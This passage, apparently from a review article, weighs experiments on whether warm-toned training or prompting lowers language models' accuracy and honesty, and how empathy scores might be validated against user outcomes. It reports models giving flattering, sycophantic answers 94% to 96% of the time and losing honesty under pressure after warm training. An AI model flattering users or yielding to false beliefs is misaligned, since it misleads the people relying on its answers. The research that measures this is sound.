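Warm training did worse than training on the original replies in four of 12 comparisons, better in seven and the same in one. For these models, most of the damage came from the conversations rather than the warmth.

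Warmth may still be part of the cause, though. If the conversations alone caused the losses, Ibrahim's cold models should have lost accuracy too, unless a concise style protects it. Those models were also larger, at 32 and 70 billion parameters, and may respond differently. And both teams found losses when they instructed a model to be warm without training it. In Shi's results, an instruction to be warm cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. But the same instruction raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt led it to reason.

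Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set that matched the tests, in two versions. Every reply in the first was warm, while the tone in the second varied with the subject, so that mathematics got direct answers and emotional support got warm ones. Most of the damage disappeared in both, but honesty under pressure still fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models after uniformly warm training, and was always higher with the varied tone. An early experiment that rewarded one model for empathy also weakened its factual recall and honesty.

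The experiments provide little evidence on whether warmth increases agreement with users, the most important question for validity. On Shi's sycophancy test, the three models gave the flattering answer 94% to 96% of the time before any training, so they had almost no room to get worse. Ibrahim did find a difference, using a test with false beliefs that was better suited to detecting one.

Warmth can make a model less accurate, but it doesn't have to. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, its mathematics score stayed within about one point and it got its best result on trivia. This is the best evidence that warmth and accuracy are separable. A test could measure them separately by pairing messages that express equal fear, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. An empathic model should comfort the person in both cases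 but agree only with the true belief.

The measure of warmth also needs checking. Ibrahim and colleagues measured it with a program that compares how likely a text is to follow "The friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of different replies to the same question, the program's scores favored the same reply as the raters only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. GPT-4o agreed with the raters 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%. So friendly wording isn't what people mean by empathy, though the program's designers meant it to measure warmth.

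### Outcomes that could validate an empathy score

To validate an empathy score, researchers would have to show that it predicts something that matters to the people a system talks to. Wang and colleagues propose user satisfaction as a check on communication skill. Satisfaction is easy to measure, but a flattering assistant would satisfy users too. Most of the research has measured how people feel just after a conversation, which is also easy to measure and which flattery would also improve. Rubin and colleagues found more positive emotions after replies presented as human, and Inzlicht and colleagues cite evidence that confiding in a chatbot can feel as good as confiding in a person.

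Preferences are slightly better evidence when they come from people who don't know the scores. In the 2026 experiment by Kumar and colleagues, an LLM judge scored conversations for empathy, and independent raters who compared pairs of them tended to find the higher-scoring one more empathic. This supports the judge's scores, but the raters were only observing, and the support came from people rather than models. The result therefore doesn't show that the score predicts how a model's replies affect someone in trouble.

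Measuring what people believe or do afterwards would separate empathy from flattery more clearly. Researchers could check whether the man with flu still takes the antibiotics, or whether the patient with the lump makes an appointment. The experiments on warmth examined only the model's answers.

The effects of using AI for months may matter most and are the least understood. Kumar and colleagues cite one study in which people had less anxiety and depression after using an LLM designed for therapy, and other work suggesting that heavy reliance on chatbots may increase dependence and reduce well-being. The psychologist Desmond Ong worries about "emotional offloading", in which people who always take their troubles to an AI never learn to handle them alone or with friends. If he is right, a high empathy score could predict worse outcomes for users, especially adolescents.

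None of these studies compared models' empathy scores with what later happened to their users. A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same assistant that differ in empathy score but match in accuracy and advice, then track their health, decisions and friendships for several months. A trial of a single therapy chatbot can't replace this test. If its users improve, the cause could be its advice, its exercises or its availability at any hour rather than its empathy.
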